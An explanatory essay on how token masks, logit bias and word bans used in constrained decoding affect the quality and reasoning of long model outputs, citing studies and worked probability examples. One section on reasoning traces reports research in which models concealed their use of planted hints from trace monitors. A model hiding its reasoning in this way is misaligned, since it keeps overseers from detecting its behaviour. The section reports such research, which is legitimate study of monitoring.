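# How token-level constraints affect coherence and reasoning in long generations

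## How a model writes when some tokens are forbidden

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It produces each new token based on all the text so far. A token-level constraint is a rule, applied by software around the model, that forbids or discourages some of the possible next tokens at each step. Developers use these constraints to make output readable by other programs, limit a model to a list of permitted answers, keep stock phrases out of its prose, and sometimes control how it reasons before it answers. A long text contains thousands of tokens, and researchers disagree about whether a constraint's small effects at each step add up to worse prose and reasoning.

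### One step of writing

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. The software then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, or takes the most likely one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

A mask intervenes before the draw. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the probabilities of the others by their total, so that they again sum to one. That total is the allowed mass, which Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write as Z_t for step t:

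new probability of a permitted token = old probability ÷ Z_t

Suppose a model must answer the question "What is the capital of France?" and assigns a probability of 0.50 to "The" (the start of a full sentence), 0.40 to "Paris", 0.02 to "London" and 0.08 to everything else. A mask permits only "Paris" and "London", whose combined probability, the allowed mass, is 0.42. "Paris" therefore rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.95, and "London" to about 0.05. "Paris" is still twenty times as likely as "London", because masking preserves the ratios between permitted tokens within a single step. But the mask rules out "The" and every answer that begins with it. The smaller the allowed mass, the more probability the mask removes, and a mass close to zero means that the mask forced the text onto a path the model considered very unlikely.

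The list of permitted tokens changes as the text grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates this with JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs. An opening curly brace is a valid first token, but once the model has begun to write the name of a field, another brace would break the format, so the software recalculates the valid tokens after every token. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) gives the general rule that a checker removes any token after which no possible completion would satisfy the constraint. The checker keeps a token if at least one valid completion exists, however improbable that completion is.

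### What a constraint restricts

Generating text under a mask is called constrained decoding, whatever the mask enforces. Its most common use is to impose a format constraint, which requires the output to have a certain structure, such as valid JSON with specific named fields.

A constraint on permitted answers restricts the content of the output. It may require a field to hold a whole number, or the reply to be either "Paris" or "London", as in an example from *Structured Outputs For Reasoning Models*, a documentation page for SGLang, a program for running language models. A mask guarantees only that the output belongs to the permitted set, which can include false statements. For example, the same page gives a small grammar that lets a model write the name of a city, then "is the capital of", then a country. With four cities and four countries, the grammar permits sixteen such sentences,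 twelve of which are false.

Bans on words and phrases remove a list of items and leave most of the vocabulary open. The list can be as short as one word. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tested their *Antislop* system with a list of 8,000 overused patterns, such as "voice barely above a whisper". Other constraints bar certain words, a language or a line of argument from the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Nguyen and colleagues class constraints on reasoning separately from those on format and on the validity of answers, because their effect depends on whether the permitted lines of reasoning are good. Developers can also leave the trace unconstrained, as with an SGLang setting that turns the mask off while the model reasons and enforces the format only on the text that follows.

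### Asking, forbidding and discouraging

A user can also ask for JSON, or ask the model to avoid a word, in the prompt. Such a request changes the probabilities that the model computes but leaves every token available. The mask doesn't affect the model's computation at that step and only restricts which tokens the software may draw from the result. The mask is more reliable. Adding one raised the score of an OpenAI model trained to follow complicated JSON specifications from 93% to 100% on OpenAI's own benchmark. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, part of the current documentation for its Claude models, warns that even careful prompting can produce malformed JSON.

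In practice, a format mask nearly always comes with a prompt instruction to use that format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) excluded from its experiments masks used without any mention of the format in the prompt, because they produced incoherent output. Comparisons of free text with masked JSON therefore usually change both the instruction and the sampling, which complicates the evidence. For banning words, instructions are less effective than masks. Paech and colleagues note that telling a model which words to avoid has limited effect and may backfire, because the instruction makes the unwanted words more prominent.

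Bans also differ in strength. A hard ban makes a token or phrase impossible, whereas a soft ban lowers its probability but still allows it when the alternatives are poor. OpenAI's help page on "logit bias" describes a setting that runs from −100 to 100 for each token. The software adds this bias to the token's raw score before converting scores to probabilities, so a bias of b multiplies the token's odds against any unbiased token by e^b. A bias of −1 cuts those odds to about 37%. A bias of −100 divides them by roughly 10^43, which is in practice a hard ban. Paech and colleagues instead multiply the probability of a phrase's first token by 10^(−10s), with s between 0 and 1. At s = 0.5 the token becomes 100,000 times less probable, but the model can still choose it if every alternative is even less likely. They intend this to suppress "tapestry" in ordinary stories while permitting it when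 a user asks for an essay about tapestries.

### Words and tokens do not line up

A mask bans a word by blocking tokens, so it can also block other words that share those tokens. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic". If a model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits the word into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also blocks "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. Their method avoids this by waiting until the whole banned phrase has appeared and then backtracking, which means deleting the text back to where the phrase began and sampling again.

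Token bans can also miss some forms of a word. "Time" with a space before it and "time" without one are different tokens, and capitalizing the word may change how it is split into tokens. OpenAI warns that a word may return in another capitalization, or spelled out in smaller tokens, even after a developer has set the bias on both common forms to −100. When a ban works, the model writes something else. If "pot" is discouraged, a sentence about what you need to make soup might end in "saucepan". That substitute works just as well for the reader, but not every word has such a close synonym.

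The mismatch is widespread outside English prose. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a word ends inside a token. In Chinese, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In German, the range was 3% to 38%. For example, one tokenizer splits "Eigelb" (egg yolk), which joins "Ei" (egg) and "gelb" (yellow), into "E", "igel" and "b". In program code, more than half of punctuation boundaries fell inside a longer token for six of the seven tokenizers.

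Cutting text in an unusual place also disturbs the model's probabilities. Xu and colleagues gave a small Llama model the text "natural language processin" and found that it gave the letter "g" a probability of only 0.002. In the training data "processing" is always a single token, so the model treats the sequence "process", "in" as evidence of a different word. When they prompted models to repeat a sentence and cut the given part in the middle of a token, the correct continuation typically received about a thousandth of the probability it had when the cut fell between tokens. Their experiments concerned prompts, but a mask that forces a token to end in a particular place can cause the same problem halfway through a text.

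Forbidding some ways of cutting up a text can even reverse the model's preference between two outputs. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) works through a case with two possible function calls, each of which the model can write with two different token sequences:

| Output | Sequence that respects the grammar's units | Sequence that crosses them |
|---|---|---|
| foo(123) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
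| bar(456) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two token sequences for foo(123) have a combined probability of 0.6. A simple mask that allows only tokens matching the grammar's own units removes the right-hand column and rescales the rest, which gives bar(456) a probability of 0.6 and foo(123) 0.4, even though both calls are valid. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* attributes this shift to naive implementations. A mask that accepts every token sequence for a valid text avoids it.

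### Reasoning traces, and what it means to trust them

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models as language models trained to reason at length in text before they act or answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Training typically rewards the final answer and does not grade the trace directly, so the trace takes whatever form helps the model reach a rewarded answer.

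A model does part of its reasoning by writing the trace. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information flows only from lower layers to higher ones, and a result can return to the lowest layer for further processing only as a written token. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. Banning a word in a finished answer may only force the model to use a synonym, but the same ban in the trace could remove an intermediate result that the model needed.

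Developers also read traces to oversee models, usually with a monitor, an automated system (often a second model) that flags suspicious reasoning. A trace's faithfulness and monitorability both affect whether this works. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a demanding test of faithfulness, requiring that the model's internal activity encode the content of the stated step and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. A trace is monitorable if a reader or a second model can detect a specified behaviour from it. The paper also requires the detection to beat a simple baseline on fresh cases, so a verdict on monitorability applies only to a particular monitor and behaviour.

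A toy case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows how a trace can be unfaithful but still monitorable. METR imagines a model given a mathematics problem that is too hard for it, along with a planted clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its trace, the model mentions a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, later asks what 16 plus 7 is, and arrives at 23. There was no dream, so the trace is an unfaithful account of where the answer came from. It is still monitorable because a reader can see that the answer came from arithmetic unrelated to the problem. In METR's actual experiments, a second model that could see the problem and the trace but not the clue caught 99.3% of the cases of clue use and correctly cleared 96.2% of the cases without it. The prompts had pushed the models to use the clues, and the traces were generated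 without a token mask.

The opposite combination is harder to demonstrate. Li and colleagues studied a model that looked for security flaws in code. When they altered one direction in its internal activity associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. They consider this evidence relevant to faithfulness, but not proof. Yet a jury of three models, given the code, the trace and the reference answer, graded the analyses with an accuracy of 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have reached by always giving the most common grade.

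*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of cases where misleading hints swayed open-weight models, the models didn't acknowledge the hint in either the trace or the answer. The difficulty of the hint seems to affect whether models acknowledge it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini models often concealed their use of a simple hint. When they followed a complex hint, they often spelled it out, because they could not reliably decode it without writing down the steps.

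*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two components of monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A token constraint could affect one without affecting the other. Requiring a trace to stay in one language might make it more legible to readers of that language, while banning certain words might leave the prose clear but cause the model to omit a step.

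### Where harm could come from

If constrained text is worse than free text, the prompt may be the cause, because an instruction to write JSON changes the model's probabilities before the mask removes any tokens. Lee and colleagues isolate this effect by running the same prompt with the mask off. Any loss in quality that remains relative to free text comes from the request.

Masking can also make the output worse by biasing sampling. Exact conditioning would sample whole texts from the unmasked model and keep only those that satisfy the constraint. Step-by-step masking generally produces a different distribution, because it allows a token without accounting for how likely the model is to then complete the text without violating the constraint.

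Even perfect sampling cannot produce good text that the constraint excludes. If the required format has room only for an answer, the model cannot write out its reasoning first. In the extreme case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the constraint excludes every correct combination of reasoning and answer, and accuracy falls to zero.

Some researchers blame the mask for the loss of quality. They argue that blocking tokens one at a time draws the text away from what the model would otherwise have written, and that better approximations to exact conditioning should recover the lost quality. Nguyen and colleagues hold that a mask does not lower accuracy as long as the prompt and expected format stay the same and the correct answer remains permitted. Lee and colleagues favour letting the model reason or draft freely before it puts the result into the required format, which they think would avoid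 most of the harm.

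## The case that forbidding tokens one at a time distorts long text

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of permitted tokens at each step but not those of whole texts, which is the main argument against it. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the standard critics use: if the unmasked model gives one permitted text twice the probability of another, that ratio should hold under the constraint. Exact conditioning meets this standard by definition, but step-by-step masking can miss it by a wide margin, and the error can grow with length.

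### From single steps to whole texts

Let P(y) be the probability that the unmasked model gives to a text y of T tokens, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A mask divides each of those probabilities by the allowed mass at that step. Multiplying the results together gives the formula that Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive for any permitted text:

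masked probability of y = P(y) ÷ (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Exact conditioning discards the forbidden texts and rescales the rest by their total probability, C:

exact probability of y = P(y) ÷ C

C is the same for every permitted text, but the product of the Z_t depends on the text's sequence of tokens. The two formulas agree only if that product is also the same for every permitted text, in which case it must equal C because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Otherwise, masking inflates the probabilities of the texts with the smallest products, which are those where the mask removed the most probability across all steps.

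*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model writes three binary digits, with 0 and 1 equally likely each time, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. The permitted texts are 001, 010 and 100. Each has probability 1/8 before the constraint, so exact conditioning gives each 1/3. Masking allows either first digit, so half of the outputs start with 1 and must end up as 100. That gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/4 each for 001 and 010. The formula gives the same result. The mask removes half the probability at two steps on the way to 100, so the product is 1/4. It does so at only one step on the way to 001 or 010, so the product for each is 1/2.

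### Dead ends

The distortion is more serious when the model strongly prefers an opening that rarely leads to a permitted ending. Suppose a text can open in two ways:

| Opening | Model's probability | Chance of a permitted ending | Share under masking | Share under exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90% | about 9% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | about 91% |

If the model wrote 1,000 texts freely, about 9 would open with A and satisfy the constraint (0.9 × 0.01), and about 90 would open with B and satisfy it (0.1 × 0.9). Exact conditioning samples from those 99 texts, so it picks A about 9% of the time. The mask permits both openings because each has at least one permitted ending, so the model still picks A 90% of the time. Later in those texts, the mask removes the forbidden continuations, which hold 99% of the probability, and the model has to use one of the few endings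 that remain.

A form that accepts only listed job titles could produce this error. Suppose the list contains "Software tester" and "Programmer", and the model is describing someone who writes programs. Without the constraint, it would write "Software developer". The mask allows "Software" because a listed title starts with that word, but then the only ending it allows is "tester". "Programmer" would have been right, but the model can't switch to it after writing "Software".

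The mask ignores the probability that the model, writing freely after a given token, would finish with a text the grammar accepts. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this probability "expected future grammaticality" in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. Exact sampling would multiply each token's probability by this quantity before rescaling. The mask in effect replaces every nonzero value with 1, so the 0.01 and the 0.9 in the table both count as 1. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that the distortion at a single step depends on how much expected future grammaticality varies among the permitted tokens. If every permitted token is equally likely to lead to a valid ending, the mask causes no distortion at that step, however much probability it removes.

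Calculating the missing quantity is impractical for a real model because it means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, and each probability depends on every token before it. Sampling whole texts and discarding the invalid ones gives exact results, but it is too slow when the model rarely satisfies the constraint unaided. Masking became popular because it avoids this extra computation.

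Park and colleagues showed the effect in a real model, Mixtral. They asked it for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time when unconstrained. They then imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1. Under the mask, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and any output that started with 0 had to finish as 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar without the prompt. If 0 and 1 are equally likely at every step, each of the 17 permitted strings should appear one time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

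On practical tasks, the distortion sometimes made results much worse and sometimes improved them. Park and colleagues had Mistral-7B write short programs in a restricted language, drawing 2,000 samples per problem with ordinary masking and 2,000 with a method that gradually approaches exact conditioning. On one problem, masking produced a correct program 12 times and the alternative 1,588 times. On another, turning full names into initials, masking succeeded 363 times and the alternative only 69, although the alternative was still far from exact conditioning on that problem. Overall, the two methods solved nearly the same set of problems. Exact conditioning restores the model's relative probabilities for permitted texts, which helps only when the model assigns higher probability to correct ones.

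### A thousand steps

Suppose that a constraint forbids only 1% of the probability at each of 1,000 steps. The chance that an unconstrained sample would contain no forbidden tokens is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the constraint forbade 0.1% at each step instead, the chance would rise to about 37%.

The calculation shows that the constrained text is unusual for the model, not that it is bad. At that rate, unconstrained text would contain about ten forbidden tokens per thousand, and the effect of removing them depends on what they are. A model that uses ten contractions per thousand tokens will almost never write a thousand tokens without one, yet formal prose without contractions is perfectly good. If the ten tokens are instead the only accurate names for something, the text would be much worse, even though the probability is still 0.00004.

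This example also contains no sampling bias. If the allowed mass is 99% at every step of every permitted text, all the products are equal, and masking gives the same distribution as exact conditioning. Bias requires the products to differ between paths, but in a long text, tiny differences at each step are enough. Compare a path on which the mask allows 99% at each step with one on which it allows 98%. After 1,000 steps, masking has raised the odds of the second path against the first by a factor of about 25,000, relative to exact conditioning. This is the best version of the argument from length, because a difference too small to notice at any one step could decide which text the software produces. However, the difference must always point the same way. If the allowed mass on each path varies independently, much of the effect cancels out.

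### Masking as repeated projection

Reddy and colleagues describe the same process geometrically. They measure how far apart two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. Of all the distributions that give no probability to forbidden tokens, the masked one is the closest to the model's own, so masking is a projection onto the permitted set, repeated at every step. The distance moved at step t is log(1/Z_t), which is zero if the mask removes nothing and large if it removes nearly everything. The "projection tax" is their name for the sum of these distances over a whole text, averaged over the texts that masking produces.

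If a constraint allows tokens holding 99% of the model's probability at each of 1,000 steps, the negative natural logarithms of the allowed mass add up to about 10. A single step with an allowed mass of 0.00004 would give about the same total, so the total doesn't distinguish many small changes from one drastic one.

The projection tax also combines an unavoidable change with sampling bias. Exact conditioning is a single projection on whole texts that moves the distribution by log(1/C), and no method that always obeys the constraint can move it less. Anything masking adds to that minimum is sampling bias. Park and colleagues use the same split to track how far a sampler is from exact conditioning. In the example with openings A and B, the tax is about 4.16, of which 2.31 is unavoidable and the rest is bias. In the 1,000-step example, all of it is unavoidable. A large projection tax is therefore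 weak evidence that better sampling would help, because the constraint alone may account for it.

Reddy and colleagues nevertheless think that the tax explains wrong answers. A JSON format forces certain tokens, such as an opening brace where the model would have begun with "Ok" or "The". The model continues from these forced tokens, so it generates its answer after an opening to which it had given a very low probability. The researchers asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and to reply with a JSON object containing only the answer. The allowed mass stayed below 0.53 throughout and was close to zero for the first few tokens. The model answered 27, with a probability of 0.46. The correct answer is 14, and 27 is the value of 2x − 1, so the model had stopped halfway through the problem. The forced braces may have caused the error, but the format also left the model nowhere to write down the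 intermediate step.

Their larger experiment is harder to explain in that way, because its format included a list of steps before the answer. They tested six models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 500 competition mathematics problems. Asking for JSON without a mask lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, while adding the mask to the same prompt lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points.

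Reddy and colleagues also found signs that the damage increases with length. Under the mask, the average probability of the tokens the model wrote fell from about 0.8 at the start to 0.35 near the 600th position. The average stayed steady in unconstrained drafts, which counts against the simple explanation that the drop occurs because only hard problems lead to answers that long. However, token probability measures the model's confidence in its wording, which can be low even in a coherent text if there were many good ways to continue it.

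The link between allowed mass and accuracy is less clear. When the models wrote a free draft before the masked answer, answers with a higher total allowed mass were more often correct (correlation 0.71). But the model with the larger rise in average allowed mass gained less accuracy. The draft raised the mass of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.46 to 0.82 and its accuracy by 6 points. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mass rose only from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy rose by almost 20 points. A good draft makes the format more likely and also contains the solution, and the solution may well matter more.

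The theory doesn't settle the matter for long texts either. Reddy and colleagues point out that masking can't change the average of a score between 0 and 1 by more than the square root of half the projection tax. This guarantee is useful when the tax is small. But once the tax reaches 2, which takes about 200 tokens at 99% allowed mass per step, the limit is 1, so quality could collapse completely or not fall at all.

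### When one token changes the outcome

The harm from forbidding a token depends on its position in the text. Most tokens could be swapped for a likely alternative without affecting the content, but a few determine what comes next. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for these "forking tokens" in the output of GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model. They started from one response to a question. At each position, they substituted in turn every alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, had the model finish the text 30 times for each, and checked whether the final answers changed. The procedure used around a million tokens per response, which limited them to about 30 examples from each of seven tasks.

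Change points, positions where the mix of final answers shifts abruptly, appeared in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 27% to 43% of responses on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and in none on a simple coin-flipping task. When the model was trying to identify an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia" in its first step of reasoning. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Some tokens that looked trivial also changed the likely answer. In a problem about electricity use, an opening parenthesis after the words "weekly consumption" made $3,528 the most likely final answer, while another token in the same place made it $504, though both answers were wrong.

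Only 7% of the short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote had a change point. This task is the closest to ordinary long prose, so the low figure is some evidence that banning words does little harm to fiction. But each story had to finish with one of two supplied endings, so a change in plot or style that didn't affect the ending would probably not have counted.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a similar study of a small Llama model, shows that discouraging a token at a fork can also improve the result. In three school mathematics problems, the model's top-ranked token was a very common one: a comma, a full stop, and "The" at the start of a solution. After each token, the model left out something it needed, such as the host when counting the guests at a birthday party. When the researchers weakened the model's internal preference for frequent tokens, a more specific word that had ranked second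 or third moved to the top, and the model went on to include the missing quantity and reach the right answer. The researchers present these cases as illustrations and do not claim that the single token caused the difference.

More recent studies of reasoning models use entropy to find forks. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and close to zero when it is nearly certain of one. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. About half the tokens had almost no entropy, and these mostly completed a word, a formula or a piece of code. The 20% with the highest entropy included many words that link or redirect an argument, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose".

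To test whether these tokens mattered, Wang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more varied when raised and more predictable when lowered. Lowering it at the high-entropy tokens hurt scores much more than lowering it everywhere else. Raising it at the low-entropy tokens could turn the output into nonsense. These results suggest that a mask can do harm by removing options where the model has a real choice to make, or by forbidding a token that the model was almost certain to need.

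The projection tax, the sum of log(1/Z_t) over a text, is a poor measure of how much a mask has changed the reasoning, because the allowed mass Z_t reflects only how much probability the mask leaves at each step. If the model is evenly split between two ways of solving a problem and the mask blocks the one that works, Z_t is 0.5 and the projection tax rises by just 0.7. Forcing an opening brace with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, even if the brace makes no difference to the solution.

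Entropy has its own weaknesses as a guide to where constraints are dangerous. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were involved in planning the solution. Most only varied the phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) reports that a position can have high entropy just because the model's probability is split between "company" and "company's". That study checks for real forks much as Bigelow and colleagues did, by swapping the token and letting the model continue. If most uncertain positions are only choices of wording, most vetoes at those positions should be harmless.

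### Continuing from text the model would not have written

A veto could also do lasting damage by leading the model to write text unlike what it was trained on. In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) describe this concern, which predates today's reasoning models. Standard training teaches a model to predict the next token in texts that people wrote. It gives the model little guidance on how to continue a text unlike those, so one odd token can lead to a worse one, and so on. In their simplest illustration, each token has a small chance ε of being wrong, and a text never recovers from a wrong token. The chance of writing n tokens without an error is then (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks exponentially with n, as in the 1,000-step example.

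The weak point of this argument is its assumption that a text never recovers. Reasoning models often write "wait" and correct themselves, and a forced token may not be an error at all. But there is recent evidence that earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long, multi-turn tasks and found that they did worse when their context included their own earlier errors. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns. Telling models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

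Hiding the earlier turns was possible because the task didn't require the model to remember them. That remedy isn't available for an essay or a proof, which depends on what came before. But the models in this experiment made their errors without constraints, so applying the finding to constrained text requires assuming that an unlikely token forced by a mask affects the model in the same way as its own mistake. That seems plausible for a token that makes a sentence false, but much less so for a brace or a synonym.

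### Formats that leave no room to reason

The most rigorous result on this side of the debate concerns formats that allow only a final answer. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model with a fixed number of layers can carry out a long chain of steps only by writing some of them down. If a grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer after a single step.

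If a grammar permits only finitely many outputs, a model bound by it provably cannot solve any problem outside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, but not deeper. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ excludes the problem of deciding whether there is a route from one point to another in a network of one-way links. If they are right, no model restricted to a bare yes or no can solve every case of this problem, however well it has been trained.

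Their companion result shows how to remove the limit. If the grammar accepts a stretch of reasoning followed by an answer in the required format, then for any procedure a computer can carry out, some model can work through it step by step while obeying the grammar. This doesn't show that a commercially trained model will reason well in the space provided.

Banerjee and colleagues' theorem leaves open what happens when a grammar permits infinitely many outputs, as a grammar with a free-text field of any length does. Banning certain words from an essay also permits infinitely many texts, so the theorem doesn't settle that case either. The result doesn't depend on sampling bias, because it would hold even under exact conditioning. It would also apply to a model that had no mask and simply obeyed a request to answer in one word.

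Their own experiments suggest that this lack of room for reasoning explains much of the loss. They gave nine models math word problems with symbols in place of numbers and required a formula as the answer. When the models wrote freely but without reasoning steps, they got 12% to 42% right, compared with 13% to 42% under a mask that permitted only a valid formula. Eight models scored within two points of their unmasked result, and the ninth did five points better with the mask. When the models could reason first, with no mask, seven of them beat their masked scores by two to eight points.

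## The case that the mask does little harm

Nguyen and colleagues argue that when the prompt and expected format stay the same, a suitable mask removes only invalid outputs, so it cannot make a model less accurate and often makes it more accurate. Their proof uses the same formula as the argument that masking biases sampling.

### The proof

Suppose the prompt and the reasoning trace are fixed, the model has only its final answer left to write, and exactly one answer, Y*, is correct. Without a mask, the model's accuracy is P(Y*), the probability that it writes Y*. Nguyen and colleagues assume that Y* satisfies the constraint. The mask then divides P(Y*) by the product of the allowed masses along the path of Y*, as it does for any permitted text.

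Each allowed mass is greater than zero and at most one, so dividing by their product cannot lower the probability. Accuracy rises if the mask removes any token that had some probability on the way to the correct answer, and otherwise stays the same. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the mask raised the probability of "Paris" from 0.40 to about 0.95.

Masking gives exactly the same probabilities as drawing a token from the model as usual and, if the token is forbidden, drawing again until a permitted one comes up. Any text that would have satisfied the constraint anyway therefore comes through unchanged. The mask alters only texts that were about to break the constraint, and Nguyen and colleagues already count those as wrong. The same holds for a model that always takes its most likely token, because the mask has no effect until that token is forbidden.

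On the path to the correct answer, a low allowed mass means a larger gain, though it is usually interpreted as a sign of distortion, as Reddy and colleagues do. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend "validity constraints", which add known facts about the answer to the rules of the format. One of their tasks asks for the last letters of four names. Given "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", a model correctly listed o, y, a and a in its reasoning but then answered "oya". With a mask that required exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa".

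### Two comparisons, two verdicts

In the earlier example with two openings, the model usually chose A over B, even though A rarely led to a permitted ending and B usually did. If the permitted B text is the correct one, then of 1,000 texts generated without the mask, about 90 are correct, 9 are permitted A texts, and 901 break the constraint. The mask doesn't change the first 99, but it forces the other 901 to a permitted ending. Of those, the 891 that opened with A become permitted but incorrect texts, and the 10 that opened with B become correct. The number of correct texts rises from about 90 to 100.

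| Correct text | No mask | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9% | 10% | about 91% |
| A | 0.9% | 90% | about 9% |

So the theorem and the claim of sampling bias are both true. Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with no mask, and masking raises accuracy from 9% to 10%. Critics compare masking with exact conditioning, which would have reached 91%. The theorem doesn't show which of these two methods is better, because exact conditioning also divides the probability of the correct text by a number no greater than one. If A is correct, masking is ten times as accurate as exact conditioning.

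Accuracy also doesn't show how the kind of error changes. When B is correct, the unmasked model produces 901 invalid texts, which a program can reject automatically, and 9 that are valid but wrong. With the mask, every text is valid, but 900 are wrong. A developer who can detect a malformed answer and try again may prefer the unmasked model, even though the mask raises accuracy by one percentage point.

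The example was built to make masking and exact conditioning disagree. Alpay and Senturk prove that, at a single step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two methods' next-token probabilities cannot exceed the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest expected future grammaticality among the permitted tokens. In the example that ratio is 90. Suppose instead that the model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, which lead to a valid text 90% and 100% of the time. Masking picks each half the time, while exact conditioning picks them about 47% and 53% of the time.

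Many format constraints should resemble this second case. A text field in a JSON object accepts almost any wording, and a model that usually complies when asked for JSON will probably finish the object whichever words it chooses. A short list of permitted job titles is riskier, because a likely first word may lead only to the wrong title. Small differences can still build up over a long text if they repeatedly favour the same kind of continuation.

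### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model answers the question about France with a correct full sentence half the time, and otherwise writes "Paris" or "London" equally often. With a mask that permits only the two names, half of the answers are correct. The mask therefore raises accuracy from 25% to 50% if the scorer accepts only a bare name, but lowers it from 75% to 50% if the scorer also accepts full sentences.

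Researchers score answers in both ways. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, a pair of markers that tells a program to display the text as code. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a failure when the prompt asked for plain JSON, though they admit this may seem harsh. They add that anyone who accepts fenced answers must write a grammar that permits them, or the mask will exclude correct outputs and the proof will no longer apply. To measure reasoning separately from adherence to the format, Lee and colleagues look for a correct answer even when the format is broken, and a mask can reduce accuracy under that scoring.

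The theorem extends to tasks with several correct outputs. Average accuracy cannot fall if the mask permits every output that the scorer would accept and the prompt, sampling settings and scoring stay the same. If a mask alone causes a genuine loss, as Reddy and colleagues report, at least one of these conditions must have failed. For example, the scorer may have accepted answers that the grammar rejected, or the mask may have blocked some of the token sequences that spell a valid text.

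A mask can remove good answers when a model has to choose a tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) tested small Qwen models that had to name one of ten software tools, or reply "None" if no tool suited the request. The mask permitted "None", yet in most comparisons the models correctly declined less often under the mask than when they wrote freely. The scoring may explain part of this, because it accepted a "None" within a longer explanation, while the mask permitted only the word itself. A model about to begin an explanation therefore had to pick one of the permitted answers instead.

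The mask also came with a rule that ended the reply after one line. Janghoon Lee tested that rule separately and found that it caused some of the loss. Anyone who simply compared masked and unmasked output would have attributed that part of the loss to the forbidden tokens. Lee and colleagues had explicitly excluded tool calls from their conclusions about format, because the constraint there helps determine which answers are possible.

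The theorem assumes a fixed reasoning trace, so it doesn't cover constraints on the trace. A constraint that permits only sound reasoning and correct answers would give perfect accuracy, but writing one would require knowing the solution in advance. Real constraints remove some good lines of reasoning and some bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues call the effect on accuracy indeterminate. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", most did slightly better or about the same on mathematics problems, but one did worse on a set of competition problems.

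The guarantee is weakest for long prose. An essay has no single correct version, and a ban on "tapestry" removes every good version that contains it. The proof covers only texts that would have avoided all forbidden tokens anyway, which is about 1 text in 23,000 in the earlier example of a 1% ban over 1,000 steps. The mask alters nearly every text, and the theorem doesn't show whether the altered versions are better or worse. That depends on how good the substitutes are, and someone has to read the output to find out.

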